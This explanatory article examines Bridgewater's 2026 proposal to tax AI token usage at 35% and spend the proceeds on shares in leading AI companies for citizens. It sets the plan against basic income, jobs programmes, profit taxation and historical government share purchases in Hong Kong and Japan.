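# Bridgewater's plan to buy shares in AI companies for the public

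## What did Bridgewater propose?

Bridgewater Associates, an American hedge fund, has proposed that the United States tax the use of artificial intelligence, spend the money on shares in leading AI companies and give those shares to citizens. Greg Jensen, the firm's managing chief investment officer, and Nir Bar Dea, its chief executive, proposed it in 2026 with other senior executives, as one of several recommendations on AI policy. The proposal includes a tax rate and a revenue estimate but lacks the detail that a bill would need.

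A hedge fund invests pooled money for large or wealthy clients, with more freedom in its methods than an ordinary investment fund has. Bridgewater, which Ray Dalio founded in 1975, describes itself as a "global macro" firm, meaning that it bases its investments on its reading of whole economies. Its clients are mostly institutions, and it manages more than $100 billion. Dalio stopped making investment decisions in 2020 and handed over control of the firm in 2022. Jensen joined in 1996 and is one of three co-chief investment officers, alongside Bob Prince and Karen Karniol-Tambour. According to Bridgewater's *Artificial Intelligence* page, a group at the firm called AIA Labs uses machine learning to earn returns in the markets. Bridgewater therefore both invests in and uses the technology it wants to tax.

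### Tokens, the token tax and shares

AI companies charge for the use of their models by the token, a small unit of text or other data. In English, a token is often a short word or part of a longer one. Suppose a company charges $5 per million tokens sent to its model and $25 per million tokens the model returns. A law firm that submits a 20,000-token contract and receives a 1,000-token summary owes 10 cents for the contract and 2.5 cents for the summary. A 35% tax on the total would add a little over 4 cents. That is trivial for one contract, but the tax grows with each task a business gives a model.

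A government could instead charge a fixed amount per million tokens, much as it taxes petrol by volume. Bridgewater's figure is a percentage, so the firm presumably means a share of the price. In *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), Irwin, Wu and Barez describe a similar tax, a surcharge on running a model, which the seller adds at the point of sale. They trace the idea to older proposals to tax robots.

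Critics doubt that a government could meter AI use well enough to tax it. Different models split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, so a fixed charge per token would tax identical work unequally. A tax on the price would avoid that problem, but many people pay a flat monthly subscription or nothing, and a company that runs a model on its own machines may never issue an invoice for it. Someone would have to assign a price to that use or leave it untaxed. The press accounts of Bridgewater's plan do not include a solution.

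The idea of a token tax predates Bridgewater's proposal, and others were also promoting one in the summer of 2026. A month before Bridgewater's version reached the news, Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that Greg Casar had introduced a bill for an excise tax on tokens. Casar is a Texas congressman who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, a group of left-leaning Democrats. His tax would pay for housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care as automation spreads. Bill Gates has also suggested taxing tokens, according to a New York Times newsletter that TaxProf Blog excerpted in *NY Times: The AI Token Tax*. Bridgewater's proposal differs from these in how it would use the money.

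Bridgewater proposed buying shares in AI companies for the public. A share is part-ownership of a company. It gives its holder a claim on the company's profits, which may arrive as dividends or through a higher share price, and usually a vote on matters such as the choice of directors. A citizen who received a share would gain or lose with the company, unlike someone who receives a fixed payment from the state.

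### From the August paper to the October reports

A week before Bridgewater published its main paper on AI policy, its three chief investment officers sent clients a more guarded note. Reuters reported on 27 July that they said regulation had a crucial role in preventing harm, but warned that it could destabilise the AI investment boom by reducing the return on capital or making the future harder to predict. A 35% tax on usage could well reduce that return too. The next day Jensen argued, in Bridgewater's *A Critical Time for AI* (2026), that AI models' growing abilities created safety risks that justified regulation. He also expected the leading laboratories to face slower revenue growth and a shortage of capital.

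The paper followed on 4 August. Bridgewater's *Research & Insights* page lists it as *Our Thoughts on What Is Likely the Most Important Policy Decision of Our Lifetime*, by Jensen, Bar Dea, Danny DeBois and Alexa Rozario. In its one-sentence summary, the firm calls for immediate policy action against "widespread societal disruption and catastrophic safety accidents" but does not mention a tax or shares.

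Jensen and Bar Dea then took their case to the public. In a guest essay in The New York Times on 14 August, they argued that choices made now would determine whether people broadly share the benefits of AI. On 27 August they discussed regulation, the risk of a major safety incident and job losses from AI in a recorded talk with their colleague Jim Haskel. Jensen spoke more bluntly on a podcast of 11 September, where he compared the moment to February 2020, just before the pandemic, and feared that governments would do nothing until AI began to kill people, according to the Chinese financial site East Money (东方财富网, 2026).

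The plan to give citizens shares became news on 5 October, when the New York Post reported that Bridgewater had informally discussed its proposals with policymakers from both parties in Washington. Two trade publications relayed the story the next day, Hedgeweek in *Bridgewater calls for AI tax and public ownership to spread benefits* (2026) and HedgeCo.Net in *Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI "Token Tax"* (2026). The description of the tax and the shares is based on these press reports, not on the paper itself. Both trade publications attribute the recommendations to "a recent paper" by Jensen, Bar Dea and other senior executives, without giving its title. They very probably mean the August paper, which matches in authors, date and call for immediate action. It is less clear how much of the share plan is in the paper and how much Jensen added in conversation.

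HedgeCo.Net calls the Washington meetings active lobbying, which may be a strong term for informal discussions. Neither publication names a politician who took part. According to HedgeCo.Net, it was still unclear in early October whether the ideas would find sponsors in Congress or remain a thought experiment.

Bridgewater's leaders kept talking about AI afterwards. Jensen spoke on 14 October about how AI and economic nationalism concentrate power. On 26 October he and Bar Dea answered sceptics of regulation in a guest essay for The Economist, and two days later the firm posted an interview of Bar Dea by David Rubenstein of Bloomberg. Bridgewater did not mention the token tax or the shares in its summaries of all three, each a sentence or two long. Given how short the summaries are, this is weak evidence that the firm has lost interest, but it suggests that the share plan is not the part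 of its programme that Bridgewater most wants to advertise.

### The plan step by step

The government would first levy a 35% tax on AI usage. Bridgewater estimates that this could raise "as much as $600bn by 2030", in Hedgeweek's wording, and HedgeCo.Net uses almost the same phrase. The figure is an upper limit, and neither publication specifies whether it refers to revenue in a single year or the total raised by then.

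The two readings imply AI markets of very different sizes. For a 35% tax to raise $600 billion in 2030 alone, customers would have to spend about $1.7 trillion on taxed AI use that year. If $600 billion is a running total, and the tax applied for four full years from 2027, it would raise an average of $150 billion a year, which requires about $430 billion in taxed spending a year. Both calculations treat the tax as a percentage of the pre-tax price and ignore any fall in use that the tax would cause. It is unclear whether Bridgewater's estimate allows for such a fall. Until the firm specifies the period, any calculation of how much of the industry the money could buy has to be done for both readings.

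The next step is to spend the proceeds on shares in "leading AI companies". Both publications use the word "buy" or "acquire", so the companies or their existing shareholders would receive money. Neither reports that Bridgewater suggested companies give up stock for free. Some critics ask whether a government that bought AI shares would in effect be giving the industry further public support.

The shares, or the ownership they represent, would then go to citizens. Hedgeweek writes of "distributing the resulting ownership to citizens" and says that Jensen favours "direct equity", while HedgeCo.Net describes Bridgewater's plan as distributing the ownership "directly". These phrases most naturally mean that each citizen would own the purchased shares in their own account, and much of the later design depends on this reading. Neither publication describes a pooled fund, in which a single public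 body would hold all the shares for citizens. Bridgewater contrasts its plan with a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone without a work or means test. Jensen prefers shares partly because politicians would have less say over when and how people benefit.

Bridgewater suggests that some of the revenue could instead pay for lower taxes on workers and support people who lose their jobs to automation. It also argues that work done by AI should not enjoy a tax advantage over work done by people. An American employer and a clerk both pay payroll tax on the clerk's wages, but an employer who gives the same work to a model pays no such tax. A token tax would narrow this gap by taxing the AI's work, and lower taxes on workers would narrow it further.

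These are sensible uses for the money, but they would leave less of it for shares. If Congress spent half of the $600 billion on tax cuts and support for the unemployed, $300 billion would be left for shares. If unemployment rose quickly, so would the pressure to spend more on support, perhaps just when citizens most wanted a stake in the companies replacing them. The reports present share purchases as the main proposal and the other uses as possibilities, but they don't specify how the money would be divided, so the amount available for shares is unknown even if the revenue estimate is right.

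Bridgewater also proposes separate safety measures. It wants closer supervision of any company that controls more than roughly 5% of American or global AI computing capacity, modeled on the rules for systemically important banks. It also wants the government to interview staff at AI laboratories regularly about the risks of new models. Jensen and Bar Dea want action on all the proposals soon, because they think the disruption will be much harder to deal with once businesses and society depend on AI.

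### What the published plan leaves open

"Leading AI companies" could mean the developers of the best models, the owners of the data centres that run them or the makers of the chips inside. Some of these businesses are small parts of much larger ones. A share in Alphabet, for example, is a share in Google's search engine and YouTube as well as its AI models. Other AI companies are private, so the government could not buy their shares on a stock exchange. Bridgewater reportedly proposed the 5% computing threshold only for supervision, and nothing in the press accounts connects it to the share purchases. The accounts also give no details of how the money would be split among the companies chosen, or who would choose them.

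The recipients are "citizens" in one sentence and "ordinary Americans" in another. This leaves open questions that a law would have to settle, such as whether children, citizens living abroad and permanent residents who pay American taxes would qualify. Equal portions for everyone would be the simplest rule, and the contrast with a universal basic income suggests something similar, but Bridgewater has not been reported as promising it. It is also unclear whether people would receive shares once or every year while the tax lasts, which would determine what someone born after the first distribution would get.

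Direct distribution would also require a broker, a bank or a public agency to open accounts for the tens of millions of people who have never owned a share, and to pass on any dividends. The choice of who runs those accounts may affect how the shares are voted. Citizens could vote their shares themselves, instruct a manager to do so or leave the votes unused. The press reports do not include voting arrangements, although buying large stakes would immediately raise the question of control.

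Bridgewater's published position does not include a rule on selling the shares. If citizens may sell immediately, those who need money will probably do so, and for them the plan will amount to a cash payment. If they must hold the shares for years, they keep their stake in the industry, but a worker who loses a job to AI in the meantime cannot sell the shares to pay the rent.

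## Why give people shares instead of cash?

A government that spends $1,000 on shares for a citizen could instead send the citizen $1,000, which they could use to buy the same shares. Bridgewater therefore needs to explain what owning shares would do for people that cash would not.

Hedgeweek paraphrases Jensen as arguing that shares, besides limiting politicians' say over the benefits, would give people a larger part in the economy than government payments would. A payment of $1,000 a year stays the same however well AI companies do unless Congress raises it, while a share becomes more valuable when investors expect higher profits. Congress can also cut a benefit in an ordinary budget to reduce a deficit, as Alaska's politicians have cut the state's oil dividend, but it would find it much harder to take back shares that people already own. The tax that pays for new shares, however, would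 depend on Congress just as a basic income would.

In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), the economists Karen Dynan and Douglas Elmendorf of Harvard and Louise Sheiner of the Brookings Institution examine a similar choice between taxing businesses more and owning part of them. They point out that a president and a narrow majority in Congress can cut a tax rate, while giving up an ownership stake would face larger legal and political obstacles. They think this difference could matter most if AI makes the owners of capital much richer, and therefore more powerful. They also quote the economics writer Noah Smith, who thinks taxes feel adversarial while a public stake gives people a sense of shared interest, "although the math isn't much different".

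Dynan and colleagues warn that people might not feel like owners if their accounts held claims they could never trade, but might make bad investments if they could trade freely. Jensen's two advantages are therefore hard to combine. If the government locks up the shares to keep people invested, it decides when they benefit, and Jensen wants to take that power away from politicians.

### The shift from wages to profits

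Jensen's case stems from a worry about who earns the country's income. Most households live on wages. If a company replaces an employee with a cheaper AI model, the money that used to go to the employee goes to the owners of the AI company, the owners of the employer or, through lower prices, customers. If most of it goes to owners, people without capital lose income to people with a lot of capital. Giving everyone some capital would offset part of that loss.

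Labour's share of American income has already fallen. Employees' pay and benefits make up roughly half of gross domestic income, the total income earned from producing the country's output, which is a clearly smaller share than around 1970. The other half includes the earnings of the self-employed, rents, some taxes and an allowance for worn-out equipment, as well as profit.

It is hard to blame much of this on AI so far. In *Assessing AI's Near-Term Effects on the Labor Market*, Jensen judged in mid-2026 that the risk of AI displacing many more workers that year was modest. Fewer than 20% of American firms told the Census Bureau they had used AI in the previous two weeks. Of those that had, more than 90% reported no effect on their employment over six months, and more of the rest reported adding jobs than cutting them. A survey about headcount reveals little about pay, so AI may still have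 held wages down. But Bridgewater's argument for shares is mainly about what might happen later.

Dynan and colleagues describe four scenarios. In the most disruptive, productivity grows one percentage point a year faster than the Congressional Budget Office projects. After thirty years the economy is about 35% larger than it would otherwise have been, but unemployment is two percentage points higher and 4% of adults have left the labour force. All of the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population. People who keep their jobs earn no more than they would have without AI, and the shares of income going to capital and labour nearly reverse. The three economists do not estimate how likely this scenario is.

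The investor Nicolas Berggruen and the writer Nathan Gardels want to prepare for such a shift with "universal basic capital", an ownership stake for everyone. *Universal Basic Capital* reports that the richest 10% of Americans owned 93% of US equity in 2024, and cites a survey in which half of Americans had less than $500 in savings. Tax breaks for savers would do little for those people, so the government would have to put in the first money.

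Berggruen and Gardels prefer capital to a basic income because of the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth concentrates among the people who already own it when the return on capital exceeds economic growth. If shares return 6% a year and the economy grows by 2%, $1,000 of shares grows to about $5,700 over thirty years with dividends reinvested. An income of $1,000 that grows with the economy rises to about $1,800 over the same period. People who spend a basic income as it arrives don't get the higher return, but neither do people who sell their shares in the first year, so the argument supports long-term saving more than it supports giving people shares.

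It also gives little support to buying only AI companies. Berggruen and Gardels admire funds that invest across the whole market and expect AI to spread through every kind of business, from accounting to grocery stores. If they are right, much of the profit from AI could go to companies that use it.

### Would AI shares make up for a lost job?

Shares in AI companies would be a useful hedge for workers if the shares gained value when AI took people's jobs. Suppose an insurance company pays a claims handler $70,000 a year, then lets her go because an AI model can do her work for $10,000 a year in computing costs.

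Suppose only one AI company sells a model good enough to do the claims handler's job. It can charge the insurer $60,000 a year and make a profit of $50,000, while the insurer still saves $10,000. If this happens in many offices at once, the AI company's profits rise sharply. The claims handler loses her wages, but her shares gain value because AI is replacing workers like her.

Now suppose five companies sell equally good models and undercut one another until the price is $12,000. The winning seller makes only $2,000 and the insurer saves $58,000. If insurers also compete hard, they pass the saving on to policyholders as lower premiums. The claims handler still loses her job, but her AI shares gain almost nothing, and may fall if investors had hoped for monopoly profits. Shares in the insurer would have helped her if the insurer had kept the saving. If the saving went to policyholders, no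 shares would have helped, and she would get only a slightly cheaper policy.

Competition would also reduce the money available for buying shares. If the tax left prices and use unchanged, a 35% tax would raise $21,000 from her old job at the monopoly price but only $4,200 at the competitive price. Cheap models might attract enough extra use to keep total revenue from falling, and the shares would also cost less, but a fund meant to protect workers shouldn't count on that.

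Jensen himself listed competition from cheaper models among the risks to the leading laboratories' revenue growth in the July talk that Bridgewater published. But in his note on the labour market, he expected demand for computing power to exceed supply well into 2027 and beyond. A shortage would keep AI expensive, but the owners of chips and data centres might take much of the gain. Citizens would then share in that gain only if "leading AI companies" included those owners.

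Even under a monopoly, the hedge would be small. If the government raised the full $600 billion, spent all of it on shares and divided them equally among roughly 340 million people, each person would get about $1,750 in shares. If the shares then tripled in value, the claims handler would have a one-time gain of about $3,500, which is less than three weeks of her old pay.

Another difficulty is that if investors already expect AI to replace claims handlers, the share price includes the profits from doing so, and the government pays for them when it buys. Citizens would still earn an ordinary return on a gift of shares, but an unusually large one only if AI companies did better than investors had expected. Dynan and colleagues warn that investors may price in much of the gain before a company sells shares to the public, so a government that wanted part of it might have to invest earlier, at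 greater risk.

### A basic income or a public job

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and would presumably pay any tax on AI companies. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argued that long-term income support would probably be necessary if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. One form he suggests is a universal basic income, which the government could fund by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains, the profits people make when they sell assets such as shares. He does not give a rate or an amount. He mentions universal capital accounts as another possibility, so he does not oppose Jensen's idea.

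Amodei would start with measures to keep people in work, such as wage insurance, which partly compensates people who have to take a lower-paid job, and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. He accepts that these measures would make the economy somewhat less efficient, but expects productivity gains from AI to cover much of the cost.

The advantage of cash is that the claims handler can spend it in the month she needs it, whichever AI company wins. But it matters where the money comes from. A tax on AI companies' profits would raise little if competition wiped out those profits. A higher tax on capital gains would also reach investors in the insurer, so it would work better if the users of AI kept the savings.

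The difficulty with a basic income is its cost. Dynan and colleagues calculate that giving every American $15,000 a year, slightly less than the poverty line for a single person, would cost more than $5 trillion. That is nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defence and interest. Bridgewater's $600 billion would pay for about an eighth of one year. Investing it in shares would not fund a basic income either. If the shares paid out 4% a year, each American would receive about $70 annually.

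Greg Casar wants to spend the proceeds of a token tax on jobs. He introduced his bill in August with two other House Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee. Osmonbekov reports that major AI companies would pay the greater of 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their revenue from AI services. Those rates would apply while unemployment was 5% or less and would increase as unemployment rose.

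Casar had explained his thinking in *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (The American Prospect, May 2026). He believes most Americans want to work and that there is plenty of useful work to do. His model is the Works Progress Administration, which employed millions of people during the Great Depression. He prefers taxing AI use to taxing profits because a tax on use would raise money even if employers fired workers before AI companies became profitable. Critics say such a tax would slow AI adoption. Casar sees that as partly a benefit, since it would give workers more time to adapt.

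A jobs programme would concentrate the money on people who need work, while Bridgewater's shares would apparently go to everyone. On the lower reading of Bridgewater's estimate, its 35% tax would raise an average of $150 billion a year. That would buy each American about $440 of shares a year, or pay for three million jobs at $50,000 each. Casar's tax would start at 2%. By the same estimate, a 2% tax on the same spending would raise less than $9 billion a year, enough for about 170,000 such jobs. The rate would go up if unemployment rose.

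Dynan and colleagues give some evidence that people value work for more than the pay. In a survey that Bharat Ramamurti published in 2025, 12,000 Americans imagined a future in which machines did almost all paid work. Asked how the government should make sure people had an income, 39% chose a guaranteed public job and 31% chose a monthly payment to every adult. Shares were not an option. In an experiment in a refugee camp, Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues found that work improved people's wellbeing more than cash alone did, and that two-thirds of those employed would have worked for a time without pay. This result may not carry over to American offices, but it is consistent with the survey.

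The government also couldn't simply repeat the jobs programmes of the 1930s, because construction now needs more skilled workers and equipment. Dynan and colleagues think caring for children and older people would suit a large jobs programme better. Care work would be a big change for a claims handler who was good with paperwork.

### The stake the government already has

Some critics would leave the tax system alone. Muresiano (2026), in *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, argued that special taxes on tokens and computing power would damage a tax code that has coped with change throughout its history. A more theoretical objection is that the public may not need shares, because a government that taxes profits already receives part of what every profitable business earns, as a silent partner would.

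The economists Evsey Domar and Richard Musgrave worked out this idea in *Proportional Income Taxation and Risk-Taking* (1944). Suppose an investor puts $100 into an AI project that will either earn a $60 profit or lose $40. The government taxes profits at 25% and refunds 25% of any loss. It collects $15 if the project succeeds and pays out $10 if it fails. A partner who owned a quarter of the project would gain or lose the same amounts.

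Unlike the tax authority, a partner would have to pay $25 for that quarter share. If the government borrowed the $25 at 4%, it would owe $1 in interest after a year, which is the whole difference between taxing and owning. A tax that exempted the first 4% of return would raise exactly as much as the purchase would earn after interest.

| What the government gains or loses | Project makes $60 | Project loses $40 |
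|---|---|---|
| 25% tax with full relief for losses | +$15 | −$10 |
| Buying a quarter of the project with money borrowed at 4% | +$14 | −$11 |
| 25% tax, with full relief, on returns above 4% | +$14 | −$11 |

Domar and Musgrave mainly wanted to know whether such a tax discourages risky investment. Surprisingly, they found that it need not. If the investor puts in $133 instead of $100, she makes $60 or loses $40 after tax, the same as with $100 and no tax, and the government bears the rest of the risk.

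On this reasoning, Congress could give citizens a stake in AI by taxing companies' profits and sending citizens the money. The stake would cover every company that pays the tax, including the insurer that replaced its claims handler, and nobody would have to guess which AI companies will succeed.

The real tax system falls well short of this ideal because American companies generally get no refund when they lose money. They can carry the loss forward to reduce tax on later profits, but a company that fails never has any. If the project in the example is equally likely to succeed or fail, the investor makes an average of $10 without a tax, $7.50 with the tax and full relief for losses, and only $2.50 with the tax and no relief. A tax without relief discourages risky investment, whereas a government that buys a quarter of the project bears a quarter of any loss.

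The government's silent stake is also smaller than the 21% corporate tax rate and the tax on shareholders suggest. Dynan and colleagues estimate that the effective tax rate on capital gains is about 9%, because owners can put off the tax by not selling and their heirs can escape it. Together with the corporate tax, this means that unusually high profits and income from existing assets are taxed at 28%. New investments that earn just enough to be worthwhile are taxed at only about 10%. They average the two rates and allow for evasion to reach 15%. The richest fifth of households, by comparison, pay an average of 25.9% on all their income. If income moved from pay to profits, the government would therefore collect a smaller share of it, perhaps when more people needed help.

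Tax avoidance increases the difference between taxing a company and owning part of it. A company can cut its American taxes by moving patents or profits to a country with lower taxes. That benefits its shareholders, who would include citizens if the public held shares.

The two approaches also treat existing owners differently. An unexpected rise in the profits tax makes their shares less valuable and gives them nothing in return, while a government that buys shares pays them the market price. Redistribution under Bridgewater's plan would therefore come almost entirely from the token tax and from giving the shares away, rather than from the purchase.

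### Taxing capital or owning it

Dynan and colleagues do not recommend one answer, because nobody yet knows which of their scenarios will happen. They expect higher taxes on capital to raise substantial revenue if profits surge, but also to reduce saving, investment and growth, and to drive some capital abroad. They also see practical problems with public ownership. For instance, if Congress taxed only AI companies to pay for it, someone would have to define an AI company or work out how much of each firm's profit came from AI.

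They nonetheless suggest that the government could begin "modest public purchases of equities" through a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) and buy more if capital's share of income grew. Congress could also pass a law to start the purchases automatically once that share reached a set level. They think this insurance might cost little but do not estimate the cost. Their suggestion gives some support to the general idea of public ownership, though a small fund that might borrow to buy shares is very different from a 35% tax and a portfolio of AI companies.

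Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood favor cash. According to Dynan and colleagues, the two economists predict in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026) that AI will push capital's share of income close to 100% and that governments will rely increasingly on taxing consumption. They propose using those taxes to pay for a basic income. An advantage of a consumption tax is that it applies whichever company earns the profit. In the claims handler's example, the owners of the AI company, the insurer or the chip maker would pay the tax when they spent their profits.

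But owners who save their gains can put off paying, and they keep whatever influence their wealth gives them. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, whom Dynan and colleagues also quote, argue that ordinary people will lose political power once AI has taken away their economic power, and that only redistributing capital itself can prevent this. This is a better argument for shares than the hope of a large payout, but $1,750 of stock gives a person little power unless millions of small shareholders can vote together.

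## How much of the AI industry could the money buy?

The figure of $1,750 a person depends on AI companies selling far more than they do now. They would need to sell about $1.7 trillion in 2030 if Bridgewater's $600 billion is a single year's revenue, or about $430 billion a year if the $600 billion is a four-year total.

Current sales are well below both figures. Anthropic's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's was about $50 billion, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026). A 35% tax on their combined revenue would raise about $46 billion a year, or $135 for each American. Google, Microsoft and smaller sellers would add to that, but an American tax might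 not cover sales to foreign customers.

To get from there to $1.7 trillion in 2030, spending would have to nearly double every year. Anthropic has grown much faster than that. Its revenue rose 45% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, reaching $16.8 billion (Wheatley, 2026, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*), and was more than twelve times what it had been a year earlier (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026*). But OpenAI's run rate barely moved in the two months to the end of November, and Anthropic warned in a filing that its own growth might slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). The lower reading of Bridgewater's estimate would require about three times the two companies' current sales, which looks within reach, while the higher reading would require thirteen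 times.

### What each person would get

At $1,750 a person, a family of four would get $7,000 in shares. On the lower reading, they would receive the shares over four years. On the higher reading, people would get more, because the tax would also raise money before 2030. If spending nearly doubled each year from 2027, the tax would raise about $1.2 trillion over the four years, or roughly $3,400 a person. These figures assume that Congress spends all the revenue on shares.

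The dividends would be tiny. Large technology companies that pay dividends tend to pay 1% of the share price or less a year, which is at most $17.50 on $1,750. Anthropic has little to pay a dividend from. It told investors that it made a profit in the third quarter on an adjusted basis, which leaves out some costs (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*). With those costs included, it made an operating loss of $567 million, according to a 24/7 Wall St. headline.

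Most of the benefit would therefore have to come from a higher share price, and people would have to wait for it. The table gives the value of $1,750 of shares if the owner sells nothing and reinvests any dividends.

| Return per year | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | $2,590 | $3,830 |
| 7% | $3,440 | $6,770 |
| 10% | $4,540 | $11,770 |

American shares as a whole have returned very roughly 7% a year above inflation over the long run. AI shares could do much better or much worse.

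### Two definitions of "leading AI companies"

The narrowest list would contain only companies whose main business is developing models. Among the leaders, that means Anthropic and OpenAI, since Google and Meta also have huge advertising businesses. Anthropic was worth about $2.2 trillion in early December 2026, and investors valued OpenAI at about $850 billion in the spring. Together that is about $3 trillion, though the OpenAI valuation is months old.

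A wider list would add the companies that make the chips and run the data centres. Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon had a combined market value of roughly $14 trillion at the end of 2025, which brings the total to about $17 trillion. LPE Project's *what a tax on ai can teach the left*, written by supporters of a plan to take AI shares rather than buy them, puts a half share in the largest AI companies at $7 trillion. That implies a total of $14 trillion, but the estimate predates Anthropic's flotation.

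| Amount spent on shares | Developers alone (about $3 trillion) | Wider group (about $17 trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| $150 billion (one average year, lower reading) | 5% | 0.9% |
| $600 billion | 20% | 3.5% |
| $1.2 trillion (four years, higher reading) | 40% | 7% |

A law could cover even more companies. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would apply to any company with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue, and would make such companies separate their AI business from the rest. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) objects that this covers a massive number of companies. If Congress used a similar test to decide which shares to buy, it would have little of the $600 billion to spend on each one.

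The table's weakness is that it uses today's prices. If customers were spending $1.7 trillion a year on AI, investors would probably pay far more for the companies that sell it, so $600 billion would buy a smaller part of them. A formula that uses the ratio of a company's value to its annual sales avoids this problem. If the tax on a company's sales buys its shares, the fraction it buys each year is the tax rate divided by that ratio.

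Anthropic is worth about 27 times its annualized sales, so a 35% tax on those sales would buy 35/27, or about 1.3%, of the company in a year. If its sales and its value both grew tenfold, the tax would still buy 1.3%. If investors came to value it at 10 times its sales, as they might with a more mature business, the tax would buy 3.5% a year, and at 5 times, 7%. The share of the developers that the public ends up owning therefore depends less on the $600 billion than on how much investors pay for each dollar of sales. A tax on Anthropic's and OpenAI's current sales would buy less than 0.3% of the wider group a year.

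### Finding enough shares to buy

A company's market value is its share price multiplied by all its shares, including those whose owners don't want to sell. The shares for sale can be a small fraction of that total, as they were when Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. Its base offering was 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion in all. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), reported that the shares closed 17% higher, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. That implies about 18 billion shares, so the offering covered little more than 5% of them.

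Those 980 million shares are a fair first estimate of Anthropic's free float, the shares available for public trading. Founders, employees and early investors hold most of the rest, and Ehsan notes that Amazon and Alphabet have billions of dollars at stake in the company. Insiders usually agree not to sell for some months after a company goes public.

By 4 December the share price was about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune, so the offered shares were worth about $118 billion. On the lower reading, the token tax would raise an average of $150 billion a year, enough to buy all of them. Buying them all would be unwise, so the government would have to keep its purchases in proportion to the float until insiders began to sell. Many index funds already do something similar, weighting companies by their free float instead of their total value.

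OpenAI is harder to buy into because no stock exchange lists its shares. The government could join a funding round, in which a private company sells new shares to investors of its choice at a negotiated price. It could also buy from employees when OpenAI lets them sell, as it did in October 2025, when staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares. Early investors might sell too, although private companies often reserve the right to block such deals. OpenAI could refuse in all these cases, and the government would have no market price to check whether it was overpaying.

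Buying Microsoft shares would be an indirect way to buy part of OpenAI, since Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after it reorganised in 2025. But well under a tenth of each dollar spent on Microsoft shares would buy a stake in OpenAI, and the rest would buy a stake in Microsoft's Windows, Office and cloud computing businesses.

Giving private shares to citizens could also trigger disclosure rules. American securities law generally requires a company of any significant size to publish accounts like a listed one once it has 2,000 registered shareholders, or 500 who are not wealthy or professional investors. If millions of citizens held OpenAI shares in their own names, OpenAI would become a public company in most respects without having chosen to. Congress could write an exemption, but then people would own shares in a company that told them very little.

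### What large purchases do to prices

A large buyer pushes up the price it pays, because it must offer more to persuade the next owner to sell. In textbook theory the effect is small. If a share is worth $100 based on its expected profits and someone bids it up to $103, other investors sell until the price falls back to $100.

The economists Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen think this happens much less than the theory predicts. In *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (2021), they estimate that each dollar investors move from bonds into American shares raises the value of the whole stock market by about $5. They attribute the size of the effect to most large investors having little freedom to sell when prices rise. A fund with a mandate to keep 80% of its money in shares sells few of them, and an index fund sells none.

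It is hard to separate buying that raises prices from good news that raises both buying and prices. Gabaix and Koijen remove the movements that all groups of investors share, then look for purchases specific to one large group. A critic can reply that a group may buy more than others because it knows something they don't, in which case the information moves the price. In *How (Not) to Identify Demand Elasticities in Dynamic Asset Markets* (2025), Jules van Binsbergen, Benjamin David and Christian Opp argue that investors' response to a higher price depends on how long they expect it to last, so economists can't infer their willingness to sell just by comparing prices with purchases.

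Applied to Bridgewater's plan, the estimate implies that $150 billion of purchases would add $750 billion to market value. But even if the estimate is right for the whole market, purchases should move the price of a single company less, because an investor who finds Anthropic too expensive can switch to another company much more easily than give up shares altogether. A token tax would also take money from customers and companies that might have bought shares with it. Two governments have bought enough shares to help narrow the range.

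In August 1998, during the Asian financial crisis, speculators were betting against the Hong Kong dollar and Hong Kong shares. Over ten trading days, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, the territory's central bank, spent HK$118 billion (about US$15 billion) on shares of companies in the Hang Seng index, roughly 7% of their total value. The index rose by about 18%, then fell by 7% on the next trading day, after the buying stopped. Some of the rise came from speculators who had to buy shares back to close their bets, so the episode is a poor guide to how steady purchases affect prices in calmer times.

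Hong Kong's experience is a better guide to getting shares into private hands. In November 1999 the government put part of its holding into the Tracker Fund, which follows the Hang Seng index, and sold HK$33 billion of units. Small investors got a discount of about 5% and free extra units if they held on for up to two years. By October 2002 the government had returned about HK$140 billion of shares to the market through the fund, more than it had spent, and still held some. But it had bought during a panic, when shares were cheap, and it sold them to people who wanted them. Under Bridgewater's plan the government would buy when AI companies were selling a lot of shares, and give the shares to everyone.

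The Bank of Japan bought shares for much longer, from 2010 to 2024. To encourage investment and raise inflation, it bought exchange-traded funds, which hold the shares in an index and themselves trade like shares. It spent about ¥37 trillion (roughly $250 billion) and came to own about 7% of the Tokyo market. Because it bought more of some companies than others, Andrea Barbon and Virginia Gianinazzi could compare how their share prices changed. In *Quantitative Easing and Equity Prices* (2019), they found that when the Bank bought an extra 1% of a company, its share price rose by about 1% and the increase lasted.

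That is probably the best available guide to buying particular AI companies. Buying 5% of Anthropic at its early December value would cost the government about $110 billion. A 5% rise in the price would then add about the same amount to the company's value, and nearly all of that gain would go to the owners who had kept their shares.

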